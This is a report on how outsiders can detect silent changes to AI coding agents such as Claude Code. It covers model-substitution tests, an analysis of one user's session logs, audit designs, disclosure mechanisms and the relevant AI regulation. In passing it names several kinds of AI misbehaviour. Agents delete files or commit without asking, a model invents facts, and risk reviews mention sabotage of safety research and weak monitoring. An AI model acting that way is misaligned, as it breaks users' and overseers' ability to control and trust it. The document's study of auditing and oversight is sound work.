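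Another method needs only the text of the replies. At a temperature of zero, the setting with the least randomness, a model should always choose its most probable token. But if two tokens are almost exactly tied, tiny variations in the server's arithmetic can decide between them, so repeating the same prompt gives different answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) calls such prompts border inputs. Even a very small change to the model tends to break the tie, and the model then gives the same answer every time.

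The method finds border inputs by sending short prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. Each later check sends five of the kept prompts, again three times each. If the model hasn't changed, a prompt with two equally likely answers gives three identical replies a quarter of the time, but all five prompts do so in only about one in 1,000 checks.

This method scored 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The closest competitor that used only text scored 0.88 and cost $67. Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 78% of 131 endpoints. They then monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected 8 changes. One matched a public changelog, in which Together AI said it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token was invisible. That could be a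 serious obstacle with coding agents, whose models often reason before they answer.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, offer a check that is hard for a provider to spot but requires the auditor to have a copy of the model. They send 100 ordinary user prompts to the API once each and to their own copy 100 times each. They then use their copy to score how predictable each answer's tokens are, and rank the API's answer to each prompt among the 100 local ones. If the models are the same, the ranks spread evenly from lowest to highest.

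The test caught hidden prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules, with an average detection rate of at least 86% across different shares of altered requests. It did badly on models compressed to 8-bit numbers to save memory. For two of the three, it raised an alarm about 5% of the time, the rate expected from false alarms alone. Outsiders can't use the test to check the model behind Claude Code, because nobody outside Anthropic has a copy of Claude.

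Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, replace the private copy with a trusted endpoint, such as the vendor's own API. They ask both this endpoint and the one being audited to pick a letter, number or colour from a list, because different models tend to choose different options. Once the auditor has the reference answers, an audit takes 250 requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048 on the four models they priced. Their 16 models included recent ones such as Claude Sonnet 5.5. Detection rates were high when one model fully replaced another, but for some models the test also flagged a minor change in settings.

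### Which tool does the model choose?

An agent acts by calling tools, and some services return the tool call without any surrounding text. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore identifies a model by the tools it chooses. The model receives a neutral request, such as scheduling a meeting, and several tools that could all do the job. The tool descriptions are similar in length and randomly ordered, so that neither length nor order affects the result. The model makes 50 choices in each of 20 situations. AgentProv then compares how often the model chose each tool with the same proportions from a trusted copy or endpoint, using the same kind of shuffling test as the probability method.

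AgentProv told apart all 630 pairs of 36 open models and never mistook a model for a different one. It also separated nine of OpenAI's closed models. A full audit takes 1,000 queries and costs less than $1.

Wang and colleagues then added system prompts to five models without changing the models. AgentProv wrongly reported a different model in 1 of 15 tests (7%), compared with 10 of 15 (67%) for MET and 8 of 15 (53%) for the rank-based test. A system prompt of a single space made MET give the same wrong result on three of the five models. AgentProv's advantage is clear, but with only 15 tests, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 30%.

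This advantage can also be a drawback for someone auditing a coding agent, because AgentProv tends to ignore a new system prompt, which is one of the changes the auditor wants to find. Combining AgentProv with a text-based test would help. If only the text-based test detects a change, a changed prompt is more likely than a new model. Wang and colleagues also compare the provider's reported input token count with their own, which can expose text that the provider has added.

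AgentProv also misses some partial substitutions. When GPT-4o mini replaced GPT-4o for some requests, the test detected the change if 40% of requests still went to GPT-4o, but not if 50% did. It would therefore miss a safety system that diverts only a few requests to another model.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | An API that returns them | $0.14 a year for hourly checks | Most endpoints don't return them |
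| Border inputs | Text and control of temperature | $2.20 a year for hourly checks | Hidden reasoning can block it |
| Rank-based test | A copy of the model | 100 queries, plus 10,000 answers from the copy | Can't test closed models |
| Choices from a list | A trusted endpoint | Up to about $0.05 per audit | Changed settings can set it off |
| AgentProv | A trusted copy or endpoint, and tool calls | Under $1 per audit | Misses partial substitution |

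None of these tests measures whether an agent acts without asking. AgentProv could be adapted to measure this by adding a tool for asking the user a question to the model's choices. If a model that used to ask before deleting a file began to delete it straight away, the proportions would change.

### What one user's logs could show

All of these methods test a model through its API, but people who use a coding agent every day produce evidence about the whole product. Claude Code saves a record of each session on the user's machine. The best-known analysis of such records accompanied the spring 2026 GitHub complaint by Stella Laurenzo. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identifies Laurenzo as senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. The version that benvanik posted reported the drop in reading before edits and also claimed that Claude was reasoning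 less, which it blamed on a change in early March that hid the reasoning from users.

The analysis estimated the length of hidden reasoning from the length of the encrypted signature on each reasoning block in the logs. In 7,146 blocks where the reasoning was still visible, signature length and text length had a correlation of 0.971.

| Period in 2026 | Estimated median length of reasoning |
|---|---|
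| 30 January to 8 February | 2,200 characters |
| Late February | 720 |
| 1 to 5 March | 560 |
| From 12 March, all reasoning hidden | 600 |

These estimates barely changed when the reasoning was hidden in March, which supports the reply from Boris Cherny (bcherny) that the change affected only the display. But they also show a large drop in February, before the hiding began, so hiding the reasoning can't explain that drop. The period of long reasoning ended on 8 February, the day before Claude Code began letting Opus 4.6 decide how long to think.

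The early figures, however, are based on little data. Benvanik says that Claude deleted the logs of most of the January work. The percentages in the analysis imply that Claude made only about 1,200 edits between 30 January and 12 February, compared with almost 15,000 between 8 and 23 March. A few unusual tasks could therefore have had a large effect on the baseline.

Some of the counts are also inconsistent. The daily counts for the script that caught Claude stopping early add up to 176, but the summary gives 173. More seriously, the reported 80-fold rise in requests to the model from February to March is probably too high, because early requests are probably missing. The analysis lists only 1,595 requests for January and February together, but its percentages imply about 16,400 tool calls in the two weeks to 12 February alone. That would be about ten tool calls per request, which is implausibly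 many.

The analysis also suggests that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its servers were busy, because the estimates varied more by hour after the March change. But the highest hourly figure, at 1 a.m., comes from just 13 blocks of reasoning.

The share of hidden reasoning in these logs rose from 1.5% on 5 March to 25% on 7 March, 58% on 8 March and 100% by 12 March. The analysis attributes this to a staged deployment. But the logs come from a single user, whose share should have jumped from zero to 100% at once if Anthropic had turned the change on account by account. This user ran many sessions in parallel, and they may have picked up the change one by one as they restarted.

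*Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported complaints like Laurenzo's on 14 April. Nine days later, Anthropic's post-mortem confirmed that Claude Code had faults. Two of the three causes it identified began within the period of the logs, which end on 1 April. Anthropic lowered the default effort in early March, when the logs already showed a decline, and the bug that discarded earlier reasoning began on 26 March. In the logs from 24 March on, the user interrupted Claude 11.4 times per 1,000 tool calls, up from 5.9 in the preceding weeks, and Claude contradicted itself more often. That fits an agent that keeps losing its reasoning, though both rates had been rising before the bug.

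The February change isn't among the post-mortem's three causes, but a separate reply from bcherny gave some reason to suspect it. bcherny had read five transcripts from another user and confirmed from Anthropic's data that every request had used high effort. Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, and the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Five transcripts are weak evidence of how common the problem was, but they show that a vendor can see more than a user, since bcherny could check the effort level and the amount of reasoning behind each invented fact the user had observed.

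The logs may since have become less useful for estimating how much Claude reasons. In June, McCanna looked for Claude's reasoning in local logs and found only a 600-character signature (*The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, 2026). Without visible reasoning, a user can't check whether the signature's length still reflects the amount of reasoning. If Anthropic changed the signature's format, a user relying on an old formula could wrongly conclude that Claude was reasoning less.

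### What a result leaves open

Tests of an API miss changes in the harness, such as the faults that Anthropic traced in Claude Code in March and April. Sending the same probes through the agent would cover the harness too but cost far more, because Claude Code can add more than 70,000 characters of instructions and tool definitions to a one-letter prompt.

A positive result doesn't reveal the cause, because the probability method reacts to a new model, a new system prompt or different hardware. Chauvin and colleagues consider this acceptable, since any of these can affect users. But the cause matters a lot to an auditor of permissions, because a model that asks fewer questions might call for new company rules, while new hardware rarely does.

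Some faults also affect too few requests for a small test to find. In August 2025, a bug at Anthropic at first sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. An auditor would have needed 373 independent requests for a 95% chance of encountering the bug at least once. Because the routing was sticky, requests within a session weren't independent, so the auditor would have needed about that many sessions.

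A provider could also recognise test queries and answer them with the original model. A request containing only the letter "x" is easy to recognise. Prompts that look ordinary or are kept private make this harder. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to copy a larger one's tool choices. The small model passed AgentProv on situations it had trained on but failed on new ones.

A provider can interfere with a test unintentionally. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring replies of at least 16 tokens from GPT-4.1 models on the marketplace OpenRouter, which blocked Chauvin and colleagues' one-token requests there. Safety classifiers can also interfere with agent tests. An auditor who checks whether Claude Code misuses passwords may trigger the switch to a weaker model and measure that model's behaviour instead.

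### A design that holds the rest fixed

An auditor can narrow down the cause by keeping as much as possible the same from one day to the next:

1. Install one version and turn off automatic updates. If the vendor stops supporting it, run the old and new versions side by side for a while before switching.
2. Set the permission mode, effort level and full name of the model explicitly, and keep a copy of all settings.
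3. Use the same established account. Reset the project after each run but keep the agent's saved flags, so that every run isn't a first session.
4. Give the agent the same tasks in the same copy of a project. Decide beforehand what counts as an unrequested action, such as a commit or a deleted file.
5. Save the complete requests and replies, including the name of the model that answered.

Some tasks should include a pause of more than an hour, since the March reasoning bug appeared only after a pause that long. Others should use plan mode.

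The auditor can then test three setups in parallel: the agent as subscribers get it, the same agent with flag fetching turned off, and a fixed set of prompts sent directly to the API. If the agent's version stays fixed, the pattern of changes across the three suggests where to look for the cause.

| Ordinary agent | Agent with flags off | Direct API | Likeliest source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Steady | Steady | A flag |
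| Changes | Changes | Steady | A server-side check or other service used by the agent |
| Changes | Changes | Changes | The model or the machines that run it |
| Steady | Steady | Changes | Something specific to the API |

The two agents may behave differently from the start, because turning off flags in Claude Code also changes how it handles calls that the server can't check. The auditor should therefore look for a change in the difference between their behavior.

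For coverage, the auditor can add a panel of 29 or more accounts and record one request from each every day. This costs little, and any new text or tool in a recorded request shows that the account has a change. The auditor can then divide the expensive runs between the two groups, with about 430 on accounts that have the change and 430 on accounts that don't. If the vendor assigned the change at random, the groups can be compared fairly without measurements from before the change. Each group should include several accounts, because any two accounts probably differ in other flags.

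At a 5% significance level, a year of daily tests would produce about 18 false alarms even if nothing changed, so the auditor needs a stricter threshold or a method designed for continuous monitoring. Chauvin and colleagues suggest CUSUM charts, which add up small deviations until the total is too large to put down to chance.

At 30 runs a day, collecting 430 runs takes about two weeks, so an auditor using this design would miss many short-lived changes as they happened. The saved runs could still be useful once someone published the dates of a change. After Anthropic's post-mortem, an auditor could have compared the 120 runs from the four days of the brevity instruction with 120 runs from the days before. That would have been enough to detect a rise in unrequested actions from 5% to about 16%, but probably not a rise to 10%.

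## What access or disclosure would let auditors see these changes?

Repeated tests can show that an agent changed in a particular week without showing what the vendor did. The vendor can usually look that up, because its servers have to store a flag's value in order to send it. It could share some of that record with the public, more with each customer, and all of it with an auditor who agrees to keep it confidential.

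### Public notices and registers

The easiest disclosure is a dated notice whenever the vendor changes which actions an agent takes without asking the user for approval. The notice should describe the change, give its start date, list the accounts and session types it covers and, later, give its end date. Anthropic came close in August when it announced the switch to auto mode in its weekly digest, but it left out several exceptions. Complete notices would prevent most cases in which auditors miss a change or get its dates or affected users wrong, and they would require little beyond staff time. A vendor that worries about biasing an experiment can publish the notice when the experiment ends. Even a delayed notice would have put the March plan-mode test on the public record.

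A vendor can announce only the changes it knows about. Anthropic couldn't have announced the reasoning bug of March 2026, but it could have announced the deliberate change that contained the bug. Users who noticed forgetfulness in their sessions would then have known to investigate that change.

The vendor also has to decide which changes to disclose. A rule limited to permission checks would have missed the plan-mode test, for example. A broader rule could cover the starting mode, permission checks, the default model and effort, and any instruction about when to ask, commit or explain.

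A public register would go further and list every flag that affects these things. Each entry would give the flag's name, the effect of each value, the built-in default, who is eligible and when the rollout percentage changed. For the invented version 3.0 and its check on deleting files, the register would show 0% on 1 March, 5% on 10 March, 10% on 17 March, 100% on 2 April and 0% on 5 April. An auditor could then tell when the check was in the code but switched off, and would see the reversal even without a second notice.

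The register is a greater risk to secrecy, because it could reveal unreleased features to competitors and show attackers which safeguards are only partly in place. The vendor could reduce both risks by publishing entries a month late, but the delay would also give it time to edit them to look better.

A standard cryptographic technique called a commitment prevents this. When the vendor changes a flag, it writes the register entry, adds a long random number, puts both through a hash function and publishes only the hash. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the entry, and the random number stops people from testing likely guesses. A month later, the vendor publishes the entry and the random number. Anyone can then recompute the hash, which won't match the published one if the vendor has altered even a single date.

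A commitment can't prove that the vendor logged every change. But auditors with test accounts could catch some omissions by looking for flags that changed on their machines on days with no published hash.

### An example of a session record

A register describes the vendor's customers as a group, so an auditor who wants to learn what one person's agent was doing in a session needs a record of that session's configuration. Claude Code's exported logs cover permission decisions but not flag values. The invented record below adds flag values for three sessions on the account in bucket 734.

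| Field | 16 March | 18 March | 6 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Model requested | M-2 | M-2 | M-2 |
| Model that answered | M-2 | M-2 | M-2 |
| Prompt hash | 7c1e | 7c1e | b940 |
| Permission mode and source | Auto, user's settings | Auto, user's settings | Auto, user's settings |
| `ask_before_delete` and source | Off, server | On, server | Off, server |
| Flags last fetched | 16 March, 09:02 | 18 March, 08:47 | 6 April, 09:15 |
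| Configuration identifier | 41d8 | a60f | e273 |

The configuration identifier is a hash of the settings that affect permissions: the version, the model, the prompt hash, the mode and the flag. Only the flag changed between 16 and 18 March, so if the agent started asking before it deleted files, the rollout is the likely reason. On 6 April the flag was off again, but the identifier didn't return to 41d8, because the vendor had also edited the prompt. If the agent now deletes files more readily than it did in mid-March, the auditor should suspect the new prompt as well as the kill switch.

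The record has to give the source of each flag value, because a flag can be off either because the server sent that value or because the fetch failed. It also needs both the requested model and the one that answered, so that auditors can detect cases like the Codex requests that went to GPT-5.2. The prompt hash should cover only the fixed text. Claude Code's prompt includes the date and the state of the git repository, so a hash of the whole prompt would change whenever either of those did. A hash doesn't reveal the wording, but an auditor can hash the prompts in a public archive and look for a match.

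The identifier also shouldn't cover every flag in the program. If 30 unrelated flags are each on for half of the accounts, there are 2<sup>30</sup> (about a billion) combinations, so nearly every account would have its own identifier. That would make accounts hard to compare and could help others track the user. With only five such flags, there are 32 combinations, and two accounts match about 3% of the time. Users could then include the identifier in a bug report without revealing much about themselves or their code.

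The program can record only what reaches the user's machine. If the server adds instructions later or runs a permission check itself, it would have to send an identifier for them with each reply. OpenAI already does something similar for Codex's model list, which has an ETag that the program uses to detect changes. The auditor would still have to trust the vendor to send the right identifier.

### A frozen release channel

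A vendor could also offer a channel in which the prompts, flags, model and server-side checks stay the same until the customer upgrades. Behaviour would then depend only on the version and the user's settings, as auditors who rely on changelogs assume. Claude Code's switch for disabling flags provides only part of this, because Anthropic can still change the model and the server-side checks.

The main drawback of a frozen channel is weaker security. If someone discovered how to get past the permission classifier, customers on the channel would remain exposed until they upgraded, and attackers could practise on a system that never changed. The vendor would also have to keep old models and classifiers running for a small number of customers.

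Mozilla handles a milder version of this problem with Firefox's Extended Support Release, which receives security fixes throughout the year but new features only about once a year. An agent vendor could similarly allow any emergency change on its frozen channel but require a notice and a new configuration identifier. This would be better than allowing only changes that make the agent more cautious, which are hard to define, as the kill switch for auto mode shows.

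Results from a frozen channel would apply only to the people who use it, so the channel would be most useful as a control. An auditor could run the frozen and ordinary versions side by side, and a growing difference between them would show the combined effect of all the vendor's changes since the freeze.

### Private access to the vendor's history

The vendor's full flag history would include every change, its exact time, the accounts affected and ideally the reason. This is the only option that could correct all the errors of a changelog-based audit for both past and future years.

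A flag that Anthropic overlooked from May 2025 to April 2026 shows how valuable such a history could be. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the flag, meant only for internal use, stopped Anthropic's filters from blocking requests for help with biological weapons on the platforms where contractors test and rate its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The flag also turned off the filters' logging, so Anthropic had no record of what they would have caught.

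Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the old transcripts. It marked 1,197 as high risk, almost all from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clear misuse. An auditor with the flag history could have asked in the first month why this flag was on for outside contractors. The auditor would have needed a record that the flag couldn't switch off and a reason to look at those platforms, which Anthropic had overlooked in its own February risk report.

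METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has worked with Anthropic's private evidence on a different subject. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) about harm from models that act against their developers' intentions. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. They agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of 15 July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards.

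METR's reviewers changed part of their assessment after reading material that Anthropic had left out of the public report, according to a Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. The material included real examples of worrying behaviour and of how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. The reviewers then considered two routes to sabotaging safety research riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than the public report suggested.

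Private evidence can also help auditors find simple mistakes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic risk report using non-public material and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". An auditor could make a similar mistake by recording a flag as "off" when the fetch failed.

For the October review, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any passage, although it made no redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced broader access for a METR team. According to 春夏冬, six METR employees now have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors and can publish without the company's approval. Anthropic can still demand redactions in agreed categories and decides what belongs in them, but METR can disclose how much access it had. The agreement excludes customer data, legally privileged information and details of model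 architecture. METR could probably see a flag's history, but might not be able to see which customers had which value.

Readers outside the company may still see little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but can't check the reasoning that depends on it.

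Private reviews are also slow. 春夏冬 reports that when the biosecurity group SecureBio reviewed part of Anthropic's February report, it received 110 extra pages and answers to more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. Over a similar period, from August to October, Anthropic changed Claude Code's starting mode five times. An auditor would need a continuous feed of flag changes to keep up. METR's assignment is to study catastrophic risks, so an auditor checking whether a coding agent commits without asking would also need a different assignment.

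### Why vendors withhold detail

Anthropic says it doesn't publish all of its safety information because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Both reasons can apply to feature flags. An attacker who has a classifier's exact rules can try different wordings in private until one seems likely to get through. Someone who knows that a new safeguard covers only some accounts can keep opening accounts until one lacks it. The hidden marks that Claude Code once put in some requests to detect resellers would have been useless if Anthropic had announced them.

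These are good reasons to keep a rule's wording or a list of accounts private, but much weaker reasons to hide that a check exists or that sessions now start in a different mode. Every affected user can see the new mode in the status bar. Outsiders already extract what appears to be the classifier's prompt from Claude Code, and OpenAI publishes the default policy for Codex's automatic reviewer in Codex's open-source code.

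Commercial secrecy was a stronger reason to withhold information in METR's November study than it is to withhold changes to permission flags. Anthropic told METR that it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A competitor would learn little about training a model from the date an agent stopped asking for permission before pushing code.

Vendors can also describe a sensitive event in general terms. Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal documents and had it review a draft of the August risk report. According to The Next Web, the model objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an important incident instead of describing it more abstractly. Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair. A company's own model is not an independent reviewer, but METR also recommended publishing four of the items that Anthropic had withheld.

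Emergencies are the best argument against requiring advance notice. If an agent starts deleting customers' files, the vendor should be able to stop it within minutes. The vendor should still disclose the change eventually. Its system could publish a commitment automatically when an engineer uses a kill switch, and the engineer could write the explanation later.

Disclosure is difficult when a kill switch turns off a safeguard. Companies need to know immediately so they can tighten their own rules, but a public notice would also tell attackers. A private alert to administrators, followed by a public notice when the safeguard is back, would protect most organisations. Individual subscribers would have to wait for the public notice unless the agent displayed a warning.

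### What the rules require after release

Some AI laws and voluntary agreements already require disclosures after a product's release, but most of the events that trigger them concern the model or the developer's plan for catastrophic risks.

| Rules | What triggers a duty after release | Would a new product default trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | A substantially modified model, or a material change to the safety framework | Only if the framework relies on the old default |
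| Illinois's SB 315 | The same, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | The same, though an auditor might examine flags that control a safeguard |
| The EU's code of practice | A change that undermines the developer's case that risks are acceptable | Possibly, but the report goes to the regulator |
| The White House accord | A pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators | It depends on what the company shows them |

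California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a transparency report when a developer releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin, 2025). Anthropic didn't need to change the model to make auto mode the default in August. On the natural reading, then, neither a new default nor a new system prompt requires a report. Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the enacted form of SB 315, supports this reading. It defines deployment as making a model available for uses that include "combination with other software", which for a coding agent is its harness.

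Auditors might also learn of changes less directly, through the safety framework in which a large developer explains how it manages catastrophic risks. In California, a developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, although DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define a material modification. If a framework relied on people approving an agent's riskiest actions, replacing those people with a classifier could count as one. But few frameworks are likely to depend on a coding agent's approval prompts, because a catastrophic risk means, for example, more than a billion dollars of property damage in one incident. A product's defaults can also change several times before the 30 days are up. Steptoe adds that developers may redact trade secrets and sensitive information from their transparency reports.

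The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires a developer's framework to cover how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to require disclosure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Vendors have a lot of freedom in setting this threshold and could choose to include permission defaults, and outsiders can hold them to what they put in writing. The Act doesn't apply to companies that only build products on other developers' models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. A company that builds a coding agent this way could change any default without having to disclose it under the Act.

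Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, a draft of California's law would have required them from 2030. The final law doesn't. From 2028, an auditor in Illinois will check a large developer's internal controls and compliance with the Act every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). To check a safeguard promised in the framework, a thorough auditor would want to know when it was on. Such an audit could have caught the flag that disabled Anthropic's biological filters.

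An audit is less likely to cover an agent that deletes a customer's files without asking. Illinois wouldn't normally count the deletion as a "critical safety incident" either, because its definition requires death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to covering product changes. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must update a model's safety report if they have reason to believe their case for its safety no longer holds. The code's examples include giving the model more tools and materially changing how AI systems use it. A new default that let an agent run far more commands unsupervised could therefore require an update, but only if it affected large-scale risks such as serious cyberattacks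 or loss of control. The full report goes to the EU's AI Office, and the public may get only a summary.

According to Anthropic, companies pledged in the White House accord of September 2026 to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Under this pledge, an auditor could examine a changed default if the company kept a history of the flags that affect permissions and agreed to share it.

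### How carmakers record remote updates

Carmakers also change their products remotely after selling them, and many countries regulate how they do it. UN Regulation No. 156, adopted in 2020, applies in the EU and Japan, among other places. It builds on type approval, in which an authority confirms that a car model meets the technical rules before anyone can sell it. The regulation counts a change to configuration parameters as a software update, so it applies even when the carmaker leaves the main program alone.

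Before an update, the manufacturer must assess and record whether it affects any approved system, or turns on a function that was absent or off when the authority approved the car. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer must go back to the authority. The manufacturer must also tell the owner what the update is for and what it changes.

The regulation provides for software identification numbers, each linked to a particular set of technical rules, such as those for steering. An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port. For each number, the manufacturer keeps a register of the relevant software before and after every update, and the authority can audit that register. A vendor could do the same for an agent, with one identifier for everything that affects its permissions. Customers would see the identifier, but only auditors would see the full register.

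The comparison with cars fails in several ways. An authority can check a car's braking against a required stopping distance, but no authority has decided how often a coding agent must ask. Approved cars of one type are also meant to meet the same rules, whereas two subscribers can have different agents because they are in different experiment groups. Finally, an inspector can check a car's braking software in the car itself, while much of an agent runs on the vendor's servers.

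Advance approval would also be too slow for many agent updates. If Anthropic had needed an authority's approval to withdraw its faulty check on shell commands in August, the check might have affected users for weeks instead of a day.

The United States doesn't use the UN system. Its carmakers certify their own vehicles, but they must file a public recall report when they fix a safety defect, even if they fix it remotely. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update that added warnings and controls to its driver-assistance system. The recall report listed the affected models, the defect and the remedy. A similar duty for AI agents would let vendors act quickly while leaving a dated public record. But recalls cover only defects and violations of safety standards. A duty modelled on them could have covered the reasoning bug of March 2026 but missed the switch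 to auto mode, which Anthropic made on purpose and considers an improvement.
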